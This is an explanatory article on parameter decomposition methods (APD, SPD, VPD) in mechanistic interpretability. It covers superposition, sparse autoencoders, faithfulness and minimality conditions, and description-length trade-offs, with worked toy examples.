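# Defining neural network features by mechanisms: parameter decomposition

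## Weights, activations and the search for a network's parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into simpler pieces that sum to the original weights. The methods search for pieces such that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

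The developers of parameter decomposition also hope it will settle what a feature is. Interpretability researchers use the word roughly to mean a property of the input that a network picks out, but they have no agreed definition. Parameter decomposition would first find the network's mechanisms, as pieces of its weights, and then define a feature as whatever property of the input brings a particular mechanism into use. How well this definition works depends on whether the weights really divide into such pieces.

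### What a network is made of

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. The basic step multiplies the current list, a vector *x*, by a grid of weights, the weight matrix *W*, to give *y* = *Wx*. Each entry of *y* is a weighted sum of the entries of *x*. The vectors computed as the network runs are called its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Multiplying by several matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so networks apply a nonlinear function in between. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is one entry of the function's output vector.

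Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back in. Some layers are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each token separately. In an MLP, one matrix computes the inputs to a row of neurons, and another maps the neurons' activations to the layer's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a single neuron's effect as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The other layers are attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, and its value and output matrices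 determine what information it moves.

We can represent a network as one vector, a point in parameter space, by listing all the weights from its matrices in a single row. A parameter component is another vector in that space, one of several that add up to the trained weights.

### Reading along one direction, writing along another

The simplest building block for a weight matrix is a matrix of rank one, the outer product of a write vector *u* and a read vector *v*. With *u* = (3, 1) and *v* = (1, 2):

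$$uv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying an input by this matrix is the same as taking the inner product of the input with *v* and scaling *u* by the result. For *x* = (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and the output is (9, 3). The output always lies along (3, 1). For *x* = (2, −1), the inner product is zero, so the output is zero and deleting the matrix would change nothing on that input.

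Every matrix is a sum of such pieces, usually in many ways. Add a second piece that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (1, −1):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&7\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One could also split *W* into its two columns, with one piece reading along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Both splits sum to *W*. Suppose the network only receives inputs along (1, 0) and (2, −1). With the first split, each of these inputs needs exactly one piece. With the column split, (2, −1) needs both, and their contributions, (6, 2) and (−7, −1), largely cancel. The reason to prefer the first split therefore comes from the inputs, not from *W* itself. Parameter decomposition applies the same reasoning to matrices with hundreds or thousands of rows.

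The standard way to split a matrix in linear algebra is the singular value decomposition, in which the read directions are all perpendicular to one another and so are the write directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways its own method differs. First, the method looks for pieces with similar effects further downstream, which takes the nonlinear functions into account. A weight may be idle because the input has nothing along its read direction, or because the ReLU neuron it feeds stays at zero. Second, the method allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which is useful because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions.

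### Neurons and superposition

Neurons were the first candidates for a network's parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the neurons of text-processing networks one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons had no such clear interpretation. The most famous of these, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An investigator who knows that one of them is active learns little about what the network has detected in the image.

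Larger units also have problems. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite evidence that representations can span several attention heads or even layers. They add that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but still a bad explanation, because it would be far longer than necessary and its terms would be polysemantic.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents or computes more things than it has dimensions or neurons, with small interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. A layer has a single number *h* to record two properties, each present (1) or absent (0). Let *h* be the first minus the second. Then ReLU(*h*) recovers the first property and ReLU(−*h*) the second, except when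 both are present, in which case they cancel and both readouts give 0. If each property is present independently in one input in a hundred, the scheme fails on one input in ten thousand. A layer that recorded the first property and ignored the second would fail on one in a hundred. Sharing *h* is better here as long as each property is present less than half the time, and its relative advantage grows as the properties become rarer. The nonlinear function is essential, because a purely linear readout of *h* captures at most half of the variance of either property, however rare the two are.

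A layer with two dimensions can hold three properties along directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −½. When one property is present at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two negative values, which are interference, to zero. If all three properties are present at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero and nothing can recover them. No arrangement avoids overlap entirely when there are more directions than dimensions. For *d* directions of unit length in *m* dimensions, with *d* greater than *m*, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 3/2, which the 120-degree arrangement attains.

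*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea standard, showed that small trained networks settle into arrangements of this kind. Its evidence that large networks do the same was more indirect. Real networks, like one of the toy models, contain a mixture of neurons that respond to a single property and polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as Shi and colleagues note. If two properties lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties, even though the directions remain perpendicular.

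In autumn 2026 several researchers reopened the question of whether neurons are bad units. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its classic examples. It attributes the apparent muddle in the early image network to faults of architecture and weak tools. It also reports that, in preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter language model, roughly 90 percent of neurons had one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced how neurons in another current model interact with the rest of the network. Most had a single role, or one that heavily outweighed the others, though some were truly polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone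 and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

These results considerably weaken the cat-and-car argument, but they do less to answer the complaint that neurons are the wrong size. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron can be perfectly interpretable and still be only part of the mechanism that recalls the fact. The work concerns only MLP neurons, so it doesn't provide a unit for the attention layers.

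### Dictionaries of activations

Most of the field responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for better units in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a long list of coefficients *f*, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

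$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda S(f)$$

where *S* penalises having many or large coefficients and *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. Researchers then examine the texts on which a given dictionary element, or latent, is active, and try to say what those texts have in common. A transcoder has a similar build but a different target: from the vector entering an MLP it predicts the vector leaving it, so that its latents stand in for the layer's computation.

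Both tools have well-documented problems. The reconstruction is incomplete. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024, explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35 percent unexplained. A dictionary's contents also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary that holds three colours and three shapes, while a larger one may hold all nine combinations, such as "blue square", because training favours one active element over two. Finally, a dictionary lists directions without explaining their geometry, such as why the days of the week lie on a circle.

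These methods had their early successes in 2023 and 2024 and remain in wide use. One open collection, Gemma Scope, supplies more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Confidence in what the dictionaries contain has fallen, though. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues froze or tightly constrained parts of the autoencoders near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, on an automated measure of how well a verbal description predicts when an element is active. Other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, so the result is more evidence against the measure than against the methods as a whole. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, also points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them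 without further assumptions.

### Starting from the weights

A neural network uses its weights to compute its activations. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations to understanding a program from its runtime variables without looking at the source code. A transcoder may predict a layer's output well, but it does so with its own weights, so an engineer cannot learn from its accuracy which of the original weights to change.

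Even with a perfect dictionary of features, the weights would be hard to interpret. We can calculate how strongly the weights connect one feature to another. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that when features pass through a narrow residual stream, some of these connections can be strong yet play no useful part in the model's behaviour, because the two features never occur together.

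Braun and colleagues give a more positive reason for starting from the weights. Training builds a network's mechanisms through repeated small changes to its parameter vector, so parameter space is the natural place to look for them. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in parameter space implements this fact, even though many neurons in several layers may take part, and that removing the vector would not change the output on inputs where the fact plays no role. Removing or scaling down part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. Their claim is a hypothesis about how networks store information, and the methods built on it are the way to test it.

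Parameter decomposition still needs activations. The 2-by-2 example above required inputs to choose between two splits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that weights alone do not determine which of many decompositions reflects what the model does. It also shows that, in its formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition.

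Three methods form the main line of work. Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD estimates how much each component matters to an output and keeps only the top few. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but each component was a vector with as many entries as the network had parameters, so a hundred components took up a hundred times the network's memory.

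*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) reduced the computing resources needed by working with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. For a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, storing each piece takes two thousand numbers instead of a million. The method, SPD, shrinks subcomponents by random amounts and checks whether the network's output stays nearly the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended the approach to small transformers in November 2025.

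Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds a search for the removals that do the most harm. Goodfire published it online on 5 May 2026, and a version of the paper followed in October. Goodfire tested it on a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is large for this line of work but tiny compared with commercial models. Cao and colleagues have since decomposed single matrices in much bigger models, up to the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, by training the pieces to reproduce each matrix's output. They left out VPD's training on removals, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments.

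## What counts as a mechanism

APD, SPD and VPD use different methods to search for nearly the same kind of component. The definition comes from an appendix to the APD paper, in which Braun and colleagues describe a class of methods they call linear parameter decomposition. It requires that the components add up to the trained weights and that most of them are unnecessary on any given input.

Write *θ* for the vector of trained weights and *P*₁, …, *P*<sub>C</sub> for the components. The first condition, parameter faithfulness, is

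$$\theta=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c$$

The vectors in a parameter decomposition must sum to the network's weights. Matching the network's behaviour is not enough, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input *x* by 2 and the result by 3 has weights (2, 3) and output 6*x*. A network with weights (6, 1) has the same output, but vectors that sum to (6, 1) are not a decomposition of the first network.

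On its own, though, the condition rules out very little, because one can choose any vectors for every component but the last and set the last to whatever is missing from the total. The second condition therefore has to rule out most of the possible decompositions, and it is hard to say exactly what it means for a network to do without a component.

### Removing what an input does not need

The obvious attempt goes as follows. For each input *x*, give every component a label *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*), which is 1 if the input needs the component and 0 if it doesn't. Then delete all the components labelled 0, run the network on what remains, and require nearly the same output:

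$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c}s_c(x)P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta)$$

Here *f*(*x* | *θ*) is the network's output on *x* when its weights are *θ*. For the decomposition to be useful, only a few of the labels should be 1.

Braun and colleagues show that this test is too weak. Suppose that all the components but the last are separate expert networks, each good at one task that the original network can do. Someone could have trained them without ever looking inside the original. The last component is the remainder:

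$$P_C=\theta-\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c$$

The components now sum to the trained weights, and on every input one expert alone gives the right answer. The decomposition passes with the best possible score, one component per input, but contains no information about how the original network works.

The toy network with the weights (2, 3) shows what has gone wrong. Suppose the expert for positive inputs is (6, 1) and the expert for negative inputs is (1, 6). Each gives 6*x* on its own. The remainder is (2, 3) − (6, 1) − (1, 6) = (−5, −4). On a positive input, the test deletes the second expert and the remainder together, and the output is still 6*x*. But if only the remainder is deleted, the weights become (7, 7) and the output becomes 49*x*. If the second expert and the remainder are both scaled down by half, the weights become (4, 2) and the output becomes 8*x*. These two components seemed idle only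 because the test always deleted them together and in full.

The stricter condition closes this gap. If a component really plays no part in the computation, removing it should be harmless whether or not the other idle components are still there, and removing part of it should be harmless too. Braun and colleagues express this with paths. Multiply each component by a factor *γ*<sub>c</sub>(*x*, *t*) that starts at 1 when *t* = 0, ends at the label *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) when *t* = 1, and never turns back on the way. For every such path and every *t* between 0 and 1, the output must stay nearly the same:

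$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c}\gamma_c(x,t)P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta)$$

A component that the input needs keeps a factor of 1, which means full strength. Each idle component's factor falls from 1 to 0 at its own pace, so the possible paths together cover every combination of factors for the idle components. With two idle components, these combinations form a square, with the intact network at one corner and the network without either component at the opposite corner. The weak test compares those two corners, while the strict test requires the same output across the whole square. With 100 idle components, the square becomes a 100-dimensional cube with 2¹⁰⁰ corners, so the methods can only check samples or approximations.

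The SPD paper replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded one. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask, and its causal importance *g*, a number from 0 to 1, is the lowest value the mask may take on a given input. The mask is *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, and the output must stay the same for every choice of *r* between 0 and 1, made separately for each subcomponent. A subcomponent with a *g* of 0 may be removed entirely, while one with a *g* of 0.3 may shrink to no less than 30 percent of its size. The VPD paper lists the same demand as a separate requirement called mechanistic faithfulness, which says that any set of components that includes the important ones must be enough to produce the output.

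The two tests can disagree about the same components. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues consider two components that push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both doesn't change the output, so the weak test may label both idle. But removing only one changes it, so the strict test counts both as important on that input.

They also give a more extreme counterexample to the weak test, which removes the experts' skill as well. Each input in the data gets its own low-rank component, which gives the right output on that input and is labelled 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A remainder, never labelled 1, makes the components sum to the network's parameters. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on the training data with one simple component per input, but it amounts to a lookup table. It is useless on a new input, and it can be built from the network's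 outputs alone. It fails the strict test because leaving in any of the thousands of components for other inputs would have to be harmless, and nothing about their construction ensures that.

Strictness also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs, a benefit that matters more for understanding a whole network. Suppose a researcher explains the output on one input with the set of components *S*₁ and the output on another with *S*₂. Under the strict condition, a network made from the union of the two sets still gives approximately the right output on both inputs, because the extra components are harmless wherever they aren't important. Under the weak test, the components could interfere with each other when combined, even if each set works alone. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single inputs to narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and from there towards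 an account of the whole model.

It also limits what the labels can do. In the comments on Apollo Research's post announcing APD, a reader worried that a trained procedure for choosing components might find mechanisms that the model doesn't have. One of the authors replied that the procedure can be arbitrarily sophisticated, because the output has to stay the same when idle components are switched back on to any degree, so the choice of what to switch off cannot itself do useful computation. This answer depends on the condition holding quite closely, and in practice the methods satisfy it only partly.

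### Why look among the weights

The definition assumes that a mechanism is a vector in parameter space. The first reason Braun and colleagues give is that training builds mechanisms by changing the weights. This shows that mechanisms are in the weights, but not that they add together. The trained weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the training steps, but a single step can alter many mechanisms, and a later step can partly reverse it.

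One can accept the premise about training without requiring the components to sum to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* mentions a rival method by Chrisman and colleagues, local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for directions in parameter space, only a few of which are active on any input. But it builds them to reconstruct gradients rather than the weights themselves. These gradients describe how a measure of the network's output on each input responds to small changes in the weights.

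The other reasons concern what parameter space contains. A mechanism should do something between everything the network does and nothing at all, and parameter space contains both extremes, since the trained vector does everything and the zero vector does nothing. Braun and colleagues suggest that a vector lies "in between" if it is shorter than the trained vector and points at least partly in the same direction. APD doesn't enforce this directly, but it is a sensible check. The expert (6, 1) fails it because it is longer than the trained vector, (2, 3).

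A vector with an entry for every weight can also represent a mechanism spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers. This freedom also allows odd-looking components. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan found it strange that a mechanism could be three times one weight minus two times another. A component can also have a negative entry where the trained weight is positive, as in the earlier split of the 2-by-2 matrix, where a weight of 1 was the sum of 2 and −1. Braun and colleagues reply that the singular value decomposition does this too and still yields meaningful parts. Sharkey, one of APD's authors, answered Filan that the method should not assume any preferred set of directions. If the nonlinear functions make the neurons the preferred directions, a good decomposition should reveal that.

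Superposition also fits, since a matrix with two rows and five columns can be the sum of five rank-one matrices, each acting on a different input. In Apollo Research's discussion, one author argued from information theory and mathematical models of superposition that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but a network cannot have more independent mechanisms than it has weights. If this is right, requiring the components to add up to the network's weights restricts the decomposition little, since parameter space has enough dimensions for all of them. The requirement would mainly exclude structure that the network never had.

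Some mechanisms act on several dimensions at once. Rotating a plane by 45 degrees takes a rank-two matrix, and if the rotation is split into two rank-one pieces, the pieces are always used together. A parameter component can have any rank, so one component can represent the whole rotation.

All of this makes parameter space a good place to search for mechanisms. It doesn't establish that a given network's mechanisms are separate vectors that sum to its parameters, with most of them inactive at any one time. That requires two further assumptions.

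### Modularity and parameter linearity

The first assumption is modularity, which means that the network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this in the VPD paper, reasoning that a network without modularity would have no separable parts to find.

Sharkey described both extremes to Filan. In the first, every ReLU neuron in a three-layer network receives a positive number on every input. The ReLUs then change nothing, so the network is three linear maps in a row, and practically every input uses all of each map. No decomposition can improve on listing the three matrices. In the second, a three-layer network handles two kinds of input with separate halves of its neurons. Splitting each layer into these halves gives six components, and each input uses three of them. If the split mixes the halves, every input uses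 all six. Minimality therefore favours the first split, but only because the network itself is divided that way.

Which parts the method separates also depends on the inputs. Filan gave the example of a car, whose speedometer and steering wheel both operate whenever someone drives. Describing them as one part takes no more machinery than describing them as two and uses one fewer component, so APD would presumably merge them. Sharkey said that it depends on what one wants the car to do. If the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it would not affect getting from A to B. The brakes are easier to separate from the engine, because much driving involves no braking. Filan concluded that the method needs varied inputs, such as a garage test that runs the speedometer while the wheel plays no role, and Sharkey agreed. A network's mechanisms are therefore always its mechanisms on some set of inputs,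 and the same weights may divide differently on another set.

The second assumption, parameter linearity, is that the network encodes its mechanisms as the two conditions require: they sum to the trained weights, and any combination of the idle ones can be removed, at least approximately. The mechanisms add as vectors of weights, but their effects on the output can combine in some other way. In the toy network, the components (2, 0) and (0, 3) sum to the trained weights (2, 3). Either component alone gives an output of zero, but together they give 6*x*.

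Parameter linearity also determines how to handle machinery shared by several tasks. Suppose two tasks both rely on a single weight with the value 1. The components for the two tasks can't each contain the full weight, because the sum would be 2. They can't each contain half either, because removing the inactive component would leave the other task with a weight of ½. The shared weight has to go into a third component that is active on both tasks. The conditions therefore favor separate components for shared machinery, whereas a lookup table would copy it into every entry.

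Braun and colleagues tested the assumption on a small network trained to compute 100 simple functions, one per input number, with only 50 neurons. The two matrices around those neurons contain 100,000 weights, which provide more than enough dimensions for 100 mechanisms. After decomposing the network with APD, they removed a random half of the components but spared those that belonged to the active inputs. In one illustration, they repeated this 10,000 times with a single input active, and the output kept its overall shape with small disturbances. When they also allowed the components for the active inputs to be removed, the error grew sharply. The separation wasn't perfect, because some components also carried part of a second function, and removing them made the output worse whenever that function's input was active.

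A success of this kind is more informative than a failure, because it shows that the network has at least one decomposition that roughly meets the conditions. A failure could have been due to the network or only to APD's search. Braun and colleagues add some theoretical support by noting that the existing mathematical constructions for computing many things in superposition store their mechanisms as a sum, and should meet the strict condition up to roughly the size of the interference. The VPD paper qualifies this, since removals chosen adversarially can make many small interferences add up. The constructions were also designed to show what is possible, so they are weak evidence about what training produces in a large model, which Braun and colleagues leave as an empirical question.

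### Counting the bits

A single component equal to the whole trained network is a useless answer, but it meets the conditions so far because it has the right sum and there are no other components to remove. Braun and colleagues therefore also require minimality (as few components as possible on each input) and simplicity (as little machinery as possible in each component). If a set of components is faithful, minimal and simple, they call those components the network's mechanisms.

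Minimality and simplicity conflict, because merging components makes them fewer but bigger. To balance them, the APD paper uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here the data are the components active on an input and the strength of their influence on the output.

For components of rank one, *A*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the influence of component *c* on input *x*, and *α* is the number of bits needed to record one such number. Recording the influence of all *C* components, zeros included, takes *Cα* bits. Alternatively, we can list only the active components, those with nonzero influence, and give each one's index and influence. An index takes log₂ *C* bits, so each active component takes *α* + log₂ *C* bits. With 1,024 components and *α* = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, and the short list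 takes 18 bits per active component. The short list takes fewer bits as long as no more than 455 components are active.

Now take two rank-one pieces that are always active together. Listed separately, they need two indices and two strengths. Listed as one component of rank two, they need one index and still two strengths. In general, then, a component costs one index plus *α* bits for each unit of its rank, summed over all the weight matrices *l* in which it has a part:

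$$L(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0\Big(\alpha\sum_{l}\mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})+\log_2 C\Big)$$

‖*A*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)‖₀ is 1 if the component has any influence on this input and 0 otherwise. The formula is the number of active components times log₂ *C*, plus their total rank times *α*. The first term measures minimality and the second measures simplicity. Inactive components add nothing to the total, and the size of the whole dictionary matters only through the logarithm, so doubling it adds one bit per active component.

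Whether to merge two pieces depends on how often they are active together. We keep *C* = 1,024 and *α* = 8, and ignore the tiny change in log₂ *C* when *C* drops by one.

| Active on this input | Kept separate | Merged | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 36 bits | 26 bits | saves 10 |
| Only one piece | 18 bits | 26 bits | costs 8 |

Let *q* be the share of inputs on which the pieces are active together, among all inputs on which at least one is active. Merging is worthwhile if 10*q* is greater than 8(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed 8/18, or about 44 percent. For other settings the threshold is *α*/(*α* + log₂ *C*). With *α* = 1 it falls to 9 percent, and with *α* = 32 it rises to 76 percent.

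*α* sets the resolution of the decomposition. At *α* = 0, rank is not penalized, and everything merges into one component, the trained network itself. As *α* grows, pieces must be active together more consistently for merging to be worthwhile. Braun and colleagues say that in the limit all components have rank one, but their formula implies an exception. Merging two pieces that are always active together, like the speedometer and the steering wheel, saves an index however large *α* is.

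The weak point of the derivation is the rank term, which is all that prevents wholesale merging. Without it, a merged pair would take 18 bits whether one piece or both were active. Merging would never add bits and would often save 18, so the useless single component would score best under the formula. A reader of Apollo Research's post asked why a component of rank two should need 2*α* bits when APD assigns it a single strength, which takes *α*. The reader thought this mattered little, because one could penalise rank on separate grounds. A co-author replied that the idea was to record each rank-one piece separately. He conceded that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying, as he couldn't yet say what the recipient of the message would do with the separate numbers.

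The VPD paper offers a better interpretation. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of recipient. One studies the whole dataset and already has the full dictionary of components, so it needs only the indices for each input. The other sees a single input and must receive the matrices themselves, whose description length grows with their rank. On this reading, *α* expresses how much the researcher values short explanations of single inputs relative to explanations that carry over from one input to the next, and no longer counts the bits in a measurement. This gives the rank term a purpose, but it also makes the resolution depend openly on what the researcher wants.

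Requiring a short description does not replace the strict removal test either. Suppose a lookup table has one component of total rank 10 for each of a million inputs. Describing the component used takes about 100 bits per input, 20 to identify it and 80 for its rank. Describing six rank-one components from a dictionary of 1,024 takes 108 bits, so the table has the shorter description. The formula gives the table a longer description only if "active" is used in its strict sense. Many of the table's other entries then count as active too, because removing certain combinations of them changes the output.

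Rank is also a rough measure of a mechanism's complexity. The formula adds up the ranks of the individual matrices, so a computation spread over three layers can have a higher total rank than an equivalent one in a single layer. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignored such differences. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues criticize their own approach more broadly because a short description of the weights in use isn't the same as a short description of the computation they perform. They know of no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

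Filan asked Sharkey why description length couldn't settle such choices by itself, as it can settle how many terms a curve needs to fit a set of points. Sharkey answered that one must first fix other quantities, such as how much error in the output to accept. He expected a range of best compromises and perhaps no single optimum. He was also unsure whether a network has true mechanisms or only a shortest explanation. He suggested that even someone who designs a small network by hand may prefer the intended explanation of it mainly because the alternatives need more parts or more complicated ones.

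## Finding the components by attribution and by random removal

The description-length formula counts active components and ranks, which change only in whole steps. That makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the current solution falls short. A small adjustment to a component rarely changes its rank or whether it is needed for an input, so the formula doesn't show which adjustments would help. APD and SPD therefore minimise smoother losses. Both start with random components and train them while the target network (the network under study) stays fixed.

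They differ mainly in how they judge whether an input needs a component: APD relies on gradients, SPD on random removals.

### How APD works

APD begins by running the target network on an input *x* and computing gradients, which give the rate at which each output changes as each weight changes. To estimate how much an output depends on a component, it multiplies each gradient by the component's entry for that weight and adds up the products. With *d* outputs, it takes the root mean square of the *d* results, so that positive and negative effects on different outputs don't cancel:

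$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f_o(x\,|\,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here *i* runs over all the weights in the network. Braun and colleagues call *A*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) the component's attribution. Computing the attributions of all the components takes one run of the network and, for each output, one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients).

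The toy network from the previous section multiplies its input by both of its weights, (2, 3). At *x* = 1 the output is 6, and the gradients are 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second. A component (1, 1) therefore gets an attribution of 3 + 2 = 5. Removing it leaves the weights (1, 2) and an output of 2, a change of only 4. The attribution overestimates the change because it is calculated as if the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout the removal.

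Even this rough estimate reveals the problem with the decomposition into unrelated experts. At *x* = 1, the expert (6, 1) has an attribution of 20 and the expert (1, 6) has 15. The remainder (−5, −4) has the highest attribution, 23, even though the weak removal test treats it as idle.

APD then selects the *k* components with the highest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network a second time with only this sum as its weights. Writing *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) = 1 for the selected components and 0 for the rest, the weights for the second run are

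$$\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$$

With *k* = 1, the toy network would run on the remainder alone and output 20 instead of 6. Training would adjust the remainder to reduce this large error.

Braun and colleagues applied the limit to a whole batch of inputs at a time, which lets a complicated input use more components than a simple one. In one experiment they set *k* to an average of 1.28 components per input and processed 2,048 inputs together, so APD kept the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch.

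The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_cP_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x|\theta),f(x|\kappa(x))\big)+\alpha\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l}\sum_m|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term is the faithfulness loss, the squared distance between the trained weights and the sum of the components. The second, the minimality loss, measures the difference *D* between the outputs of the two runs. It trains the selected components to be sufficient, and doesn't count them because *k* already limits their number. The constants *α* and *β* weight the second and third terms.

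The third term, the simplicity loss, is a proxy for rank, which is the number of a matrix's singular values (the scaling factors in its singular value decomposition) that aren't zero. APD raises the singular values *λ* of each selected component in each matrix *l* to a power *p* of at most 1 and adds up the results. This sum is the Schatten norm raised to the power *p*. With *p* = ½, a matrix with singular values 4 and 0 has a penalty of 2, while one with singular values 2 and 2 has a penalty of about 2.8. Training therefore favours components concentrated in few directions. The experiments on trained networks used milder values of *p*, 0.9 and 1.

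Computing a singular value decomposition for every component at every training step would be slow. APD avoids this by storing each component's part of a matrix as a sum of outer products of read and write vectors. It uses the length of each read vector times the length of its write vector in place of a singular value.

Matching the output may not be enough, because the selected components could produce the same output by a different computation. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also required the second run to reproduce activations inside the network. They did not want to match all activations, because in superposition the unused mechanisms add small interference, which a later nonlinear function filters out. A run without those mechanisms should lack this interference. They had no principled rule for choosing which activations to match.

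### Where APD runs into trouble

Memory is the most obvious obstacle. Every APD component has an entry for every weight, and a larger network probably contains more mechanisms too. Braun and colleagues estimated that memory use would grow, in the worst case, with the square of the number of weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a language model with VPD, they used 38,912 rank-one pieces for matrices with about 28 million weights in total. Storing that many APD components would take more than a trillion numbers, whereas the rank-one pieces take fewer than 150 million.

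Choosing *k* was difficult even in networks small enough for APD. In the network that computes 100 simple functions, each function was active on 1 percent of inputs, so an input needed one function on average. But *k* = 1 gave poor results because some batches contained more active functions than APD was allowed components, which encouraged single components to implement two functions. Raising *k* to 1.28 almost eliminated such batches but gave most others more components than they needed, and APD used the extra ones to spread one function over several components. When Braun and colleagues then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a sizeable minority of the functions.

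They could at least calculate a sensible starting value because they had designed the data, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses on a typical sentence. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer largely removed the dilemma in a two-layer version of the network, because a rank-one matrix could not hold two of the functions. SPD later used rank-one pieces as its basic unit.

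The selection also makes training unstable. A component that falls just below the cutoff gets no correction from the output error on that batch, and a tiny change in its attribution can bring it back in. Some components stop being selected on any input. To end up with 100 useful components, Braun and colleagues started with 130 in the one-layer network and 200 in the two-layer one. They also tried penalizing attributions directly instead of selecting components, but this worked less well, and they did not know why.

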